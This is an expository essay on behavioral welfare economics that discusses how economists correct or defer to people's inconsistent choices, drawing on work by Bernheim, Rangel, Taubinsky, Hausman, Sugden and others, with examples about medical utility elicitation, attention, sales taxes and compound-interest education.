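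In a hypothetical case, a patient says she would rather live with chronic pain than have an operation that either cures or kills, unless the chance of a cure is at least 90 percent. If full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, expected utility theory implies that life with pain is worth 0.90 to her.

But suppose her other answers show that she counts losses double, treats a 90 percent chance of a gain as if it were 70 percent, and treats a 10 percent chance of a loss as if it were 15 percent. Call the value of life with pain *u*. If that life is her starting point, a cure is a gain of 1 − *u* and death is a loss of *u*. At the point where she can't decide, the two balance:

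> 0.70 × (1 − *u*) = 2 × 0.15 × *u*

The solution is *u* = 0.70. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, give the general formula:

> *u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / [*w*⁺(*p*) + *λw*⁻(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the chance of a cure at which the patient can't decide, *w*⁺ and *w*⁻ convert true probabilities into the weights she gives them for gains and losses, and *λ* measures how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains.

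Suppose a surgeon offers an operation with an 80 percent chance of a cure. A doctor who values life with pain at 0.90 will decline it for the patient, and one who uses the corrected figure of 0.70 will accept. The second doctor is putting the patient through an operation she said she would refuse, on the grounds that she would want it if she weighed the risks properly.

Correcting the patient's probabilities is much easier to defend than correcting her loss aversion. Her chance of dying is a matter of fact, so treating 10 percent as 15 percent looks like an error. But she can care more about losing the life she has than about gaining a better one without having any facts wrong. If the doctor corrects only the probabilities and still counts her losses double, the operation is worthwhile only when the chance of a cure is above about 82 percent, so the doctor should decline it. The decision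 to operate therefore depends on treating loss aversion as a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues did not consider it one in their study of mugs, and Lipman and colleagues correct for it but explicitly decline to call it irrational.

Lipman and colleagues note that the correction formula is valid only if people take the impaired state of health as their starting point, as the example assumes.

Prospect theory describes fairly well how people answer such questions. Lipman and colleagues asked 99 students in Rotterdam to imagine having 20 years left to live in each of three states of poor health. In one task, the students chose between such a life and a gamble on full health or death. In the other, they chose between that life and a shorter one in full health. Researchers usually get different values from these two methods, and at first Lipman and colleagues did too. They then measured each student's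 loss aversion, weighting of probabilities and valuation of extra years, and corrected the answers accordingly. After the correction, the two methods no longer gave significantly different values for any of the three health states. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker had also removed the discrepancies between two methods in their own experiment.

A later test had more mixed results. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement*, found that of the theories tested, prospect theory best fitted people's answers. But it improved on expected utility theory mainly when people compared a sure thing with a gamble, as the patient did, and not when they compared two gambles.

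These results support prospect theory as a description of the answers, but they don't show that the corrected value is what the patient wants. If her loss aversion is a real preference that affects the two kinds of question differently, correcting for it will also bring the answers closer together.

### Options that a shopper never noticed

People may also pass over the best option because they never notice it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a shopper has a stable ranking of products and chooses the best of those she notices. The analyst can see only what was on sale and what she chose. To infer more, the analyst must also assume that removing a product she hadn't noticed doesn't change which other products she notices.

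Suppose a shopper takes *x* when *y* is also available, but takes something else once *y* has sold out. If she hadn't noticed *y*, she would have noticed the same products after it sold out and taken *x* again. So she must have noticed *y*, and since she took *x* anyway, she prefers *x* to *y*.

The person in the earlier example chose *x* from {*x*, *y*}, *y* from {*y*, *z*}, *z* from {*x*, *z*} and *x* from all three. Removing *y* from the full set changes her choice from *x* to *z*, so she prefers *x* to *y*. The analyst can't tell where *z* ranks. She may like it best and have overlooked it whenever *y* was available, or like it least and have overlooked *x* when only *x* and *z* were available. P\*, by contrast, ranks *y* above *z*.

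Masatlioglu and colleagues also construct a case in which P\* ranks two products in the wrong order. A supermarket sells up to four products in two aisles, with room for two in the first. It always puts *y* and *z* in the first aisle whenever it stocks them. *x* and *y* come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and *t* goes in the first aisle only if there is space after the supermarket has placed everything else. The shopper likes *t* best, then *x*, then *z*, then *y*, but she visits only the first aisle.

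| In stock | In the first aisle | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *z*, *t* | *y*, *z* | *z* |
| *x*, *z*, *t* | *x*, *z* | *x* |
| *x*, *t* | *x*, *t* | *t* |
| *x*, *y* | *y* | *y* |

Whenever the shop has *y*, *x* is in the second aisle, so she never takes *x* when *y* is in stock. P\* therefore ranks *y* above *x*, though she prefers *x*. An analyst using the attention model infers the correct ranking. When *y* sells out, her choice changes from *z* to *x*, so she prefers *z* to *y*. When *z* sells out too, her choice changes from *x* to *t*, so she prefers *x* to *z*, and therefore to *y*.

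Bernheim and Rangel partly answer this, since they accept that an analyst should make allowances for a person who is known to misjudge what is available. But their analyst would need evidence other than the shopper's purchases to learn about the aisles, whereas Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer what she overlooked from those purchases.

Their assumption about attention is reasonable for someone who looks only at the first page of search results or compares only the three cheapest suppliers. It is less reasonable for a crowded shelf, where removing products a shopper hadn't noticed may help her spot another one. The assumption can at least be tested against data, because the preferences inferred from it must never form a cycle.

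Economists usually learn most about a shopper's preferences when her choices are consistent, but Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer them only from inconsistent choices. A shopper whose choices are perfectly consistent may be taking the best of everything on the shelf, or she may notice only the product she takes, and the analyst can't tell which.

The model in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel 2025) gets more out of limited data by assuming more. People with the same tastes and income decide whether to buy a product, but each of them ignores it if it costs more than some personal limit. Suppose that 80 percent buy at $4, half buy at $8, and nobody buys at $10 or more. If at least a few people consider the product at every price, then it must be worth $10 to everyone, because anyone who noticed it at a lower price would buy it.

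This changes the estimated harm of raising the price from $4 to $8. Under the standard model, in which everyone pays attention but tastes differ, the 30 percent who stop buying valued the product at no more than $8, so each loses at most $4. In Patel's attention model, each of them loses $6, because they no longer get a $10 product for $4. Both models predict the same purchases. Patel proves that the attention model can explain any data that a widely used version of the standard model can, and that it implies larger losses when prices rise. An economist who wants to use the higher figure needs a reason beyond the purchase data to believe that people weren't paying attention.

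### Sales tax on the price tag

An experimenter can try to avoid modeling attention by making the relevant information hard to miss. Chetty, Looney and Kroft did this with sales tax in a 2009 study that Patel describes. Shoppers saw the tax only at the register in one setting, while the posted price included it in the other. The total cost was the same, but people bought significantly less when the posted price included the tax.

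Chetty and his coauthors then assumed that shoppers choose correctly when they see the full price. This assumption lets an economist measure the harm from overlooking a tax. Suppose a shampoo has a $10 price tag and 80 cents of tax. A shopper who thinks it is worth $10.50 and forgets the tax buys it for $10.80, which leaves her 30 cents worse off. She would not have bought it if the tag had said $10.80. Economists don't need to explain why she forgot, because they can compare how much people buy when the tag includes the tax and when it doesn't.

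In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, this prunes the purchases that people made without seeing the tax. The experiment shows that the tag affects what people buy, but it doesn't prove that those purchases were the mistakes. Perhaps seeing the tax annoys shoppers so much that they refuse things they would be glad to own, in which case the ordinary tag leads to better choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky object more generally that any model of choice can be interpreted as an account of welfare in more than one way, and that an economist who labels one part of it as the true preference settles the question "by assumption."

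The usual interpretation of the tax experiment is still more believable. It is easy to imagine a shopper forgetting a tax that isn't on the price tag and so being wrong about what she will pay. But that is a claim about what shoppers believe, and sales figures alone can't confirm it. An economist could test it by asking shoppers, before they reach the register, how much they expect to pay.

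## Counting as mistakes only choices based on a misunderstanding

Bernheim came to think that economists should make checks like asking shoppers what they expect to pay before they overrule anyone's choice. In the position he set out in 2016 and restated with Taubinsky in 2018, a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. Bernheim therefore needs evidence of a misunderstanding, whereas advocates of preference purification need a model of how a bias works. Without that evidence of a misunderstanding, he lets the choice stand, even if it looks odd.

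### Judgments about ends and judgments about means

In Bernheim's main example, a woman chooses between two closed boxes. The red one contains apples and the yellow one contains pears. She once looked inside both, but her memory is poor and she now thinks the yellow box contains bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, so she picks the yellow box. If she looked again, she would pick the red one, because she likes apples more than pears.

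She doesn't care about the boxes themselves. Choosing between them takes an indirect judgment, a judgment about the means to something she wants. Her ranking of apples above pears is a direct judgment, about outcomes she values for their own sake. Her indirect judgment was poor because it led her away from what she directly judges better, but her preference for apples is not a mistake.

Perhaps people want fruit only for the pleasure of eating it, in which case choosing between open boxes is also an indirect judgment. But that judgment is well informed if she has eaten apples and pears before and knows how each will make her feel.

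Bernheim defers to all direct judgments, and to indirect judgments that rest on a correct understanding, because behavioral economists have found faults only in indirect judgments. An analyst who thinks the woman likes pears too little disagrees with her about what makes her life good, which is for her to judge. By this standard, the doctor who decides for the unconscious patient could correct for any misunderstanding she had of the risks, but not for her loss aversion itself.

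None of this assumes that people have a complete ranking of outcomes in mind, and Bernheim doubts that they do. On a given evening, someone may be worried about a family quarrel, pleased with a success at work, enjoying a glass of wine and itching from a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling of how well life is going. People weigh such things only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind. Two conflicting choices can therefore both express a person's own judgment.

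Bernheim defers more to people's choices than to their answers to questions about happiness, even though people may put both together on the spot. He argues that a planner wants to select the option that will benefit a person most, and that people weigh things up for this same purpose when they choose for themselves. In a survey, he says, they weigh things up to fit the wording of a question. A woman at a party may choose soda because she has to drive home, but still say that wine would make her happier, because her idea of "happy" leaves out the drive.

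### Two conditions for a mistake

Under Bernheim's definition, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- The person chose on a picture of the options and their results that conflicts with the information available to them. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
- Another option was available that the person would choose over this one in a setting without that failure.

The definition avoids the circularity described earlier because neither condition refers to true preferences. Both conditions are necessary. The woman is wrong about the yellow box whatever her tastes, but if she likes pears more than apples, she picked the right box for the wrong reason. A person who picks *x* in one frame and *y* in another has also not made a mistake if they understood the options both times.

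Bernheim and Rangel's example of an obvious mistake is an American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into the road, although he knows that British traffic comes from the right. Most of us would pull him back and expect him to thank us. Bernheim's definition doesn't require us to call his choice stupid, which isn't an objective judgment, or to say that he obviously wants to live, which assumes that we already know his preferences. The visitor looked only to the left, people are known to cross roads out of habit, and afterward he might say that he thought it was safe, all of which is evidence of characterization failure. If he also waits for traffic whenever he looks both ways, his choice meets the second condition too.

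Bernheim and Taubinsky make the test more precise by writing the person's problem as

> choose *x* from *X* to maximize *u*(*g*(*x*)).

Here *X* is the set of options, *g* gives the outcome of each option and *u* is the person's judgment of outcomes. A critic could object that the person is wrong about *X*, like the shopper who never visits the second aisle, or about *g*, like the woman with the boxes. Both are characterization failures. Bernheim and Taubinsky reject objections to *u* as grounds for calling a choice a mistake. Failing to pick the option that maximizes *u* could also count as a mistake, if an analyst could detect the failure without already knowing *u*. Bernheim and Taubinsky leave open whether that is feasible. When people blame a choice on weakness of will, for instance, they usually assume that they know what the person really wanted.

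Some conflicts between choices will remain after this test. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather when people chose affected their decisions about the future, and they know of no objective reason to treat the choices made in rain, rather than those made in sunshine, as mistakes. They also accept that both the early and the late lunch order could be legitimate. In such cases Bernheim keeps both choices and falls back on P\*, which leaves the options unranked.

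### Finding the misunderstanding

Regret alone is poor evidence of a mistake. Suppose the woman opens the yellow box, sees the pears and says she would have been happier with apples. She may have misremembered what was inside, or she may have known about the pears and changed her mind. Treating her regret as proof of a mistake would favor her later judgment over her earlier one for no good reason. But if she says that she had forgotten about the pears, had expected bananas, and would have picked the red box if she had remembered, she has identified both the misunderstanding and the choice she would have made without it.

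One way to detect a misunderstanding without relying on people to admit it is to test whether they understand the concepts that a choice depends on. A person who can't work out compound interest, for example, will probably misjudge an investment described by its interest rate.

Another way to identify a misunderstanding is to study attention and memory. Voters tend to favor the names at the top of a ballot. If eye-tracking showed that they hardly looked at the lower names, and they later couldn't recall them, we would have reason to think they chose from only part of the list. Bernheim and Rangel's work on addiction relies on similar evidence from neuroscience.

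Economists can also ask people factual questions and check the answers. Bernheim imagines a student who has just taken her first physics test and will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passed. When asked, she says she passed 70 percent of her science tests over the past three years. The true figure is 90 percent, and once she learns this, she will pay up to $80. If further questions reveal no other errors, the analyst can discard the $60 valuation and keep the $80 one. If someone had offered her the ticket for $70 before she learned this, she would have turned it down and lost $10 of value.

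This approach works even when the analyst cannot infer the student's beliefs from her bets. The analyst never learns her true chance of passing, and the approach works whether she would enjoy the money more after passing, when she could celebrate, or after failing, when she would need cheering up.

Sometimes the analyst can remove a misunderstanding without measuring it. For the bettor who thinks that tails is due after a run of heads, Bernheim suggests renaming the two sides of the coin before each round, such as "cats" and "dogs," without revealing which is which. The chances are still even, but the bettor can no longer connect the next flip with the previous ones, so the price they offer is a better guide to what the bet is worth to them.

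Evidence that someone knows a fact doesn't show that they used it. In the sales tax study, shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax, so Bernheim thinks economists still have to show that people forget about it while they shop.

### A neutral adviser as the benchmark for a nudge

Bernheim applies the same test to nudges. A man who knows little about personal finance would save nothing if left alone. Government advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 percent of his income, though they contain no useful information. He misunderstands his options with or without the advertisements, so neither choice shows which is better for him. Officials who prefer that he save 10 percent are relying on their own opinion.

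To avoid this, Bernheim asks what the man would choose after working through the decision with an expert adviser who explains the consequences of each option clearly without recommending any. Suppose he shows that he has understood and decides to save 8 percent, but would pick 10 percent if his only alternative were to save nothing. The best policy is then to give him the adviser. If advisers are too expensive to provide for everyone, the advertisements are the next best thing, because they move him to the option he would prefer with a proper understanding. If he had chosen to save nothing rather than 10 percent after the same conversation, the advertisements would have made him worse off.

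Bernheim points out that it would be circular to treat people's choices after a course as the standard, because this assumes that educated people choose correctly. A course can also change behavior through social pressure or respect for authority.

### Valuing the same payment twice

Bernheim shows how to measure the harm from a misunderstanding by comparing two investments. One puts $10 into an account that pays 6 percent a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. The other pays $24 in 15 days. Since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97, the two pay nearly the same amount. The most a man would pay for the first is *p*\*, and the most he would pay for the second is *q*\*.

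If he ignores compounding, he will expect the first investment to pay 60 cents a day in interest, or $19 in all. Suppose he is willing to pay three-quarters of what he expects to receive in 15 days. Then *p*\* is $14.25 and *q*\* is $18. At a price of $16, he will turn down the first investment even though the payment is worth $18 to him, losing $2. His loss is greatest, at nearly $3.75, when the price is just above $14.25. At prices below $14.25 or above $18 he loses nothing, because he would make the same decision if he understood compounding.

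The most he can lose is therefore |*q*\* − *p*\*|. The same formula applies if he overestimates compound interest, but then he loses by paying too much. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range, his expected loss is proportional to the square of the gap between *q*\* and *p*\*, because a wider gap makes a loss both more likely and larger on average.

This calculation takes *q*\* as correct. The plain description makes that plausible, but the price difference doesn't prove it, since the two descriptions might just bring different things to mind. Bernheim would also test the man on compound interest. If he fails, the analyst has grounds for discarding *p*\*.

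### Why a lesson raised test scores without improving choices

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, used this comparison to find out whether financial education helps people choose. They ran two experiments online, with 504 people in 2014 and 401 in 2018. Randomly chosen participants watched a video about compound interest, narrated almost word for word from a popular investment guide. A control group watched a similar video on another investment topic. In the second experiment, both groups also did practice problems and received automatic feedback.

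Everyone then valued ten future payments, each described in two ways. For example, one payment was described both as $2 invested at 6 percent a day for 36 days and as about $16 in 36 days. The researchers didn't tell participants that the descriptions matched. At the end, participants took a five-question test on compound interest. To encourage careful answers, the researchers paid each person based on either one randomly chosen valuation or their test score.

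| | Control, 2014 | Video only, 2014 | Control, 2018 | Video with practice, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Value of a future dollar described as an investment | 59¢ | 73¢ | 60¢ | 75¢ |
| Average gap between the two valuations, per future dollar | 24.4¢ | 22.9¢ | 25.7¢ | 18.6¢ |

By the usual measures, both lessons worked equally well. Scores rose by about 30 percentage points, and people valued the investments more highly, which looks like progress because most people underestimate compound interest. But in the first experiment, the gap between the two valuations barely changed, and the small change could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the gap fell by 28 percent.

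The video without practice raised valuations across the board. This helped the roughly 60 percent of people who would otherwise have undervalued the investments, but it led others to overvalue them, or to overvalue them by more. With practice and feedback, the video raised valuations only among those who would otherwise have undervalued the investments.

To find out which part of the video had changed people's choices in the first experiment, Ambuehl and colleagues split it into two shorter ones. One kept the teaching, including a rule for estimating how long money takes to double, but left out the exhortations. Its viewers scored 65 percent on the test and valued a future dollar at 63 cents, which was not clearly different from the control group's valuation. The other dropped the rule and kept the exhortations, such as a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful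 force in the universe. Its viewers scored 49 percent but valued a future dollar at 78 cents. Apparently, people who had learned the rule didn't apply it when they chose, while those who had heard the exhortations became more enthusiastic about anything that earned interest.

The slogans narrowed the average gap to just under 20 cents. Ambuehl and colleagues think they did so by pushing people upward in general, since the improvement did not seem to come from better understanding. This happened to help on average because more people were too low than too high, but it could do harm in a group with the opposite tendency.

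The evidence for practice and feedback is good but has more complications. The two experiments took place four years apart with somewhat different groups of people, although an analysis of the combined data suggests that this doesn't explain the contrast. A bigger complication is that the lesson with practice also raised the value people placed on plainly described payments by about 8 cents per dollar, and those valuations were supposed to be the fixed standard. Ambuehl and colleagues still find a clear improvement after adjusting for this change, but they assume that the lesson affected some other bias and not what people would want if they were free of bias. Bernheim's own view of preferences gives some reason to doubt this, because the lesson may have changed how people weigh the future against the present.

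### If nearly every choice involves some misunderstanding

Few people fully understand what they are choosing. Someone who wants a snack for the pleasure of eating it has to predict that pleasure, and many of the Amsterdam employees seem to have predicted their hunger badly. If every choice involved such an error, Bernheim's rule would leave no choices to defer to. Bernheim admits that some form of paternalism would then be unavoidable, but answers that most behavioral economists find problems with human decision-making only in limited areas.

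That is an empirical claim and could be wrong. The second condition in the definition gives a better reply, because it excludes the many misunderstandings that don't affect a choice. The woman may be wrong about where the apples were grown, but her error makes her choice a mistake only if knowing the truth would change it.

Other misunderstandings are harmful but hard to detect. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a man who likes oranges best, then bananas, then apples, but who always mistakes apples for oranges. He will take an apple over a banana every time, so his choices never conflict. An analyst can discover the error only by creating a situation in which the man knows which fruit is which. Bernheim insists that some such situation must exist. If a man would not order salad under any circumstances, an economist who claims that the man really prefers it has made the preference up.

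People can also have several misunderstandings at once, and correcting only one can make their choices worse. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of calorie labels. If people who eat too much also overestimate the calories in their food, accurate labels may lead them to eat even more.

The compound interest experiments face a version of this problem. People in the control groups valued a plain promise of a dollar in 72 days at only about 70 cents. This discount is so steep that Ambuehl and colleagues suspect other biases, such as too much weight on the present or doubt about getting the money, even though every participant had first watched a video in which Bernheim vouched for the payments. So the plain description may have removed one misunderstanding but left another.

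They prove that, under certain conditions, an economist can still compare the lessons. Suppose that distrust makes a man value every promised payment a fifth less. He values a plain promise of $24 at $16 instead of $20, and an equivalent investment that he misunderstands at $12 instead of $15. The measured gap is $4 and the true gap is $5, but a lesson that halves one also halves the other. The general result is an approximation and requires the other biases to distort both valuations in the same way. It lets an economist judge remedies for one misunderstanding without correcting the other biases, but a planner still couldn't conclude that the payment is worth only $16 to him.

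### Who decides which facts matter

Bernheim's definition compares a person's picture of the options with the information available to them. The American in London knows which side the traffic comes from, so his choice clearly counts as a mistake. Sunstein's dieter, who orders high-calorie lunches without knowing what is in them, is a harder case. If the menu lists the calories, he has overlooked available information. If the restaurant publishes them only on its website, or not at all, someone has to decide what counts as available. A narrow reading of "available" would mean deferring to his choice of lunch, while a broad one would allow a planner to overrule many choices that people make without doing research.

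The analyst also has to judge which consequences the person cares about. The second condition helps, because whether the person changes their choice shows which facts make a difference. But people can change their choices for reasons other than better understanding. If a man orders salad instead of steak after watching a film about slaughterhouses, he may have learned something that matters to him, or the film may just have made him queasy. To tell which, the analyst has to know whether he cares how his food is produced.

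Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that every method based on choice requires the analyst to judge what people care about, and that formal methods for this are underdeveloped. They suggest that, for now, analysts look at how a feature of the situation affects choice, ask people what they care about, or use introspection. Bernheim adds that asking people whether they care about something is less troublesome than asking how much. That is fair, though their answers may still depend on how the question is worded.

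The neutral adviser has the same difficulty. An adviser on retirement should surely explain how much income a given rate of saving will provide. It is less clear whether to mention how many people die before they retire, or how happy retired people are. These facts could also change how much the man saves, but no adviser could mention every relevant fact. So even an adviser who recommends nothing has to judge what matters in someone else's life.

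Deferring to direct judgments is also a value judgment. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that some writers would refuse to defer to sadistic choices, however well the person understood them. So the objection is correct, and Bernheim's test can't make the measurement of welfare free of values. But it makes some disputes easier to settle. Two economists who disagree about whether the man should save more can test whether he understands compound interest, even if they still disagree about what else he needs to know.

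## The view that no rational self lies beneath the biases

Removing a person's errors gives a planner a single standard of welfare only if the person would then choose the same thing however the options were presented. Infante and colleagues argue that economists have no good reason to expect this. Someone with perfect attention, information and self-control might still choose cake over fruit when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit over cake when the fruit is there, in which case a planner could not call either choice a mistake.

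Their argument has four steps:

1. Purification needs latent preferences that don't depend on the frame.
2. Those preferences are supposed to be the person's own judgments.
3. Some way of reasoning within the person must therefore make them consistent.
4. No psychological theory describes reasoning that does this.

The first step of the argument comes from Thaler and Sunstein, who object to relying on cafeteria customers' actual choices because those choices depend on how the food is displayed. Their own standard is what an idealized customer would choose, and the same objection would defeat it if that choice also depended on the display.

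The second step distinguishes purification from ordinary paternalism. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrules the child for the sake of its health. The parent doesn't think the child is making a mistake, since the child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it. Thaler and Sunstein, by contrast, promise to make people better off as judged by themselves.

That promise makes consistency hard to explain. People who care only about price can rank electricity deals consistently because prices have an order. But if Joe's ranking of cake and fruit doesn't reflect anything outside him, its consistency has to come from the way he thinks. Economists describe this way of thinking only as free of flaws such as lapses of attention and self-control. Psychologists can explain the effect of a food display without assuming that anyone thinks this way. A prominent display draws attention to some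 features of the food, and people then give those features more weight. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to Hausman, that calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to that explanation.

Preference purification requires a reasoner that they call the "inner rational agent" and picture as trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They argue that economists proceed as if this agent existed, even if economists don't believe it does. They think that in many cases there may be no latent preferences to measure, and this, rather than the difficulty of measuring them, is their objection.

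### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it. Infante and colleagues imagine a second customer, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of everything in every publication and database. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, what SuperReasoner chooses is what Joe truly prefers, so the cafeteria's director needs to know whether the display would still affect SuperReasoner.

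Michael Bacharach's work on how people frame decisions gives one reason to think that a reversal in someone's choices might not be a mistake. For example, Joe might see "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back" one day, and "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back" another, and take the item at the front both times. He contradicts himself only if an apple at the front is the same thing as an apple at the back, and decision theory has no rule for which things are the same. But a planner can explain away any reversal in this way, and then has no guide to what to put on the counter. Infante and colleagues, who make this argument, think it has less force against Hausman, who holds that some features of a situation ought to be irrelevant.

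Their other argument grants that an item's position is irrelevant. Hausman defines a preference as the ranking a person reaches after considering everything they think bears on the value of the options. On this definition, SuperReasoner can't prefer the cake for being at the front, but he may have no preference between the cake and the fruit. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but what he knows may not settle how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. He still feels Joe's pull toward the item at the front, and giving in to it breaks no rule of sound reasoning, so he could take the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday without making an error.

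Hausman accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options. It wouldn't help the director to insist that a truly rational person must fill the gaps. SuperReasoner might then have to pick a ranking arbitrarily and stick to it, and the director can't learn anything about Joe from a ranking picked by tossing a coin.

One might object that inconsistent preferences are irrational if other people can exploit them. An agent who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* might pay a little for each swap and end up with the same item and less money. Infante and colleagues reply with the example of a person who never trades. She keeps a mug if she has one, and does the same with chocolate, so no frame-independent ranking fits her choices. But because she refuses every trade, nobody can take her money through a series of swaps.

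The SuperReasoner argument shows that people can reverse a choice without error, but not that they usually do. SuperReasoner would never pay more for identical electricity, for example. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, therefore sees no need to abandon true preferences as a standard, but thinks economists must find the source of each reversal before they correct it. The director has a good reason to discount Joe's choice of cake if a pillar hid the fruit, but not if he saw both and the display tipped a close decision. This is a sensible response to the critique, though it requires economists to learn much more than that two choices conflict.

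### Why a reflective "System 2" does not help

Thaler and Sunstein base much of their psychology on a distinction that Kahneman made famous, between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Readers might easily equate System 2 with the inner rational agent and System 1 with the shell around it.

But a slow decision isn't necessarily consistent. Kahneman himself argued in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. To identify the inner agent with System 2, an economist would have to show that reflection produces complete rankings that don't depend on how the options are framed. SuperReasoner can reflect as long as he likes and still find nothing that settles the choice between cake and fruit.

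Infante and colleagues also argue from evolution. The automatic processes are older, so they must once have produced reasonably successful behavior without the reflective ones. The reflective processes came later and may have developed to support decisions rather than to make them alone. This argument is suggestive but far from decisive, since an ability that evolved late can still work well by itself. It does show that economists can't just assume System 2 can work independently.

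Infante and colleagues allow that models with two systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They are more doubtful about extending them to ordinary inconsistencies. One model, for example, explains why students are so cautious about gambles in the laboratory by assuming that the typical student has deliberately limited their access to cash to control their spending.

The same gap appears in the formula that corrects an unconscious patient's survey answers as if she had false beliefs about probability. Researchers tell people the probabilities in these surveys, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1 percent chance would surely repeat that figure if asked. She knows the probability but weighs it in a way that violates expected utility theory. This weakens the case for correcting how she weighs probabilities, even though that correction looked easier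 to defend than correcting her loss aversion.

Infante and colleagues would still let the doctor use the formula to tidy up the patient's answers and reach a decision, which they call "regularisation." An economist who maps unemployment similarly has to assign a single home to a job seeker who has two or none, and nobody thinks this uncovers the person's real home. Infante and colleagues object only if the doctor claims that the patient had the tidy preferences all along.

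### Joe's sugar binges

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents, but denies that purification needs them. He describes a version of Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that Joe would choose fruit if he weren't prone to such lapses. This inference is based on Joe's own aims and regrets and requires no theory of how a perfect reasoner would weigh them.

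Infante and colleagues reply by adding detail to the story. Their Joe always says that his health and appearance matter, but also that life's small pleasures do. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks a person can be a slave to resolutions. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, he chooses it. Later, when he looks in the mirror and thinks about his waistline, he deeply regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and bought the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that while still in the cafeteria. Asking him which situation shows his true self would not settle the matter, because his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked.

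The two sides assume different things about Joe. Hausman's inference is reasonable if Joe regrets the cake whether he is hungry or full, and before eating it as well as after. But if he regrets it only when he looks in the mirror, the inference favors his judgment at that moment over his judgment at other times for no good reason. An observer could find out which is true of a particular person, but not from a single expression of regret.

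Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what an unbiased presentation is. Experimenters can ask a person to choose between two options, or ask how much money each is worth to them. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of options the two methods systematically produce opposite rankings.

This view is less of a problem for Hausman than for many economists, because he doesn't think that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people. If Joe's preferences don't settle what is good for him, Hausman can turn to other evidence, such as what we know about health, but then he no longer relies on Joe's judgment alone.

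### Defining purified preferences by consistency

The philosopher Lukas Beck defines purified preferences without mentioning any process of reasoning, a definition Hausman's reply lacked. He imagines a version of the person whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, but who otherwise differs from the actual person as little as possible. The purified preferences are the ones this version has, however they arose.

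Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, yet intends to choose cake. Hausman concludes that we can make these attitudes consistent with one change, by replacing Joe's intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit.

We can also make Joe's attitudes consistent with one change by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Beck sees this problem and proposes that when two consistent versions of Joe are equally close to the real one, we may consult common knowledge about welfare, such as the fact that living healthily is generally good for people. This position is coherent and does remove the inner agent. But the answer in the disputed case then depends on a general view about health rather than on Joe's attitudes. And if Joe values both health and small pleasures, his attitudes may not conflict at all.

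In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025, *Philosophy of Science*) also separates whether preferences are good from how they arise. Fumagalli defends the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer on the basis of accurate information and considered judgment. People can meet this standard without SuperReasoner's perfection, and even with partly inconsistent preferences. An economist can check whether someone has accurate information and whether their preferences form a cycle without assuming there is a rational agent inside them. Fumagalli adds that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off by their own goals, since people with cyclical preferences risk a sure loss.

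This answers the charge that every appeal to informed preferences assumes an inner agent, but it doesn't settle what the cafeteria director should do. Joe is well informed about cake and fruit, and he would be consistent whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit. The threat of a sure loss can show that some preference in a set has to change, but not which one.

Thoma tries to defend a different method, the unambiguous choice relation P\*. She bases people's interests on their desires about features of the options, such as taste, price and healthiness. People combine these desires when they choose, and if the desires are vague, there may be several acceptable ways to combine them. Joe's choice of cake and his choice of fruit can then both be acceptable. P\* leaves cake and fruit unranked, and on Thoma's account this is correct, because nothing about Joe determines which is better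 for him. If he always chooses one option over another, his desires probably favor the one he chooses.

Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, answers that people's sense of what matters may be as sensitive to passing cues as their choice of snack. He cites Kahneman's observation that we overrate the importance of whatever we are thinking about. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a complete ranking from Joe's fundamental interests. It is a smaller problem for P\*, which leaves more options unranked if Joe's interests shift with the display and his choices shift with them.

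Thoma (2026) has since used the point about vagueness to criticize purification itself. *The precision fallacy* observes that standard models treat people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy, and describes purification as futile.

### How much of the critique applies to Bernheim

Bernheim also rejects the idea of true preferences, and when two choices conflict, he keeps both unless he finds a misunderstanding. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) defends this approach against Sugden's 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, whose critique includes Bernheim and Rangel's method. According to Fumagalli, Bernheim doesn't assume that people have a single frame-independent ranking of all the options, or that they would reveal one if they made no errors.

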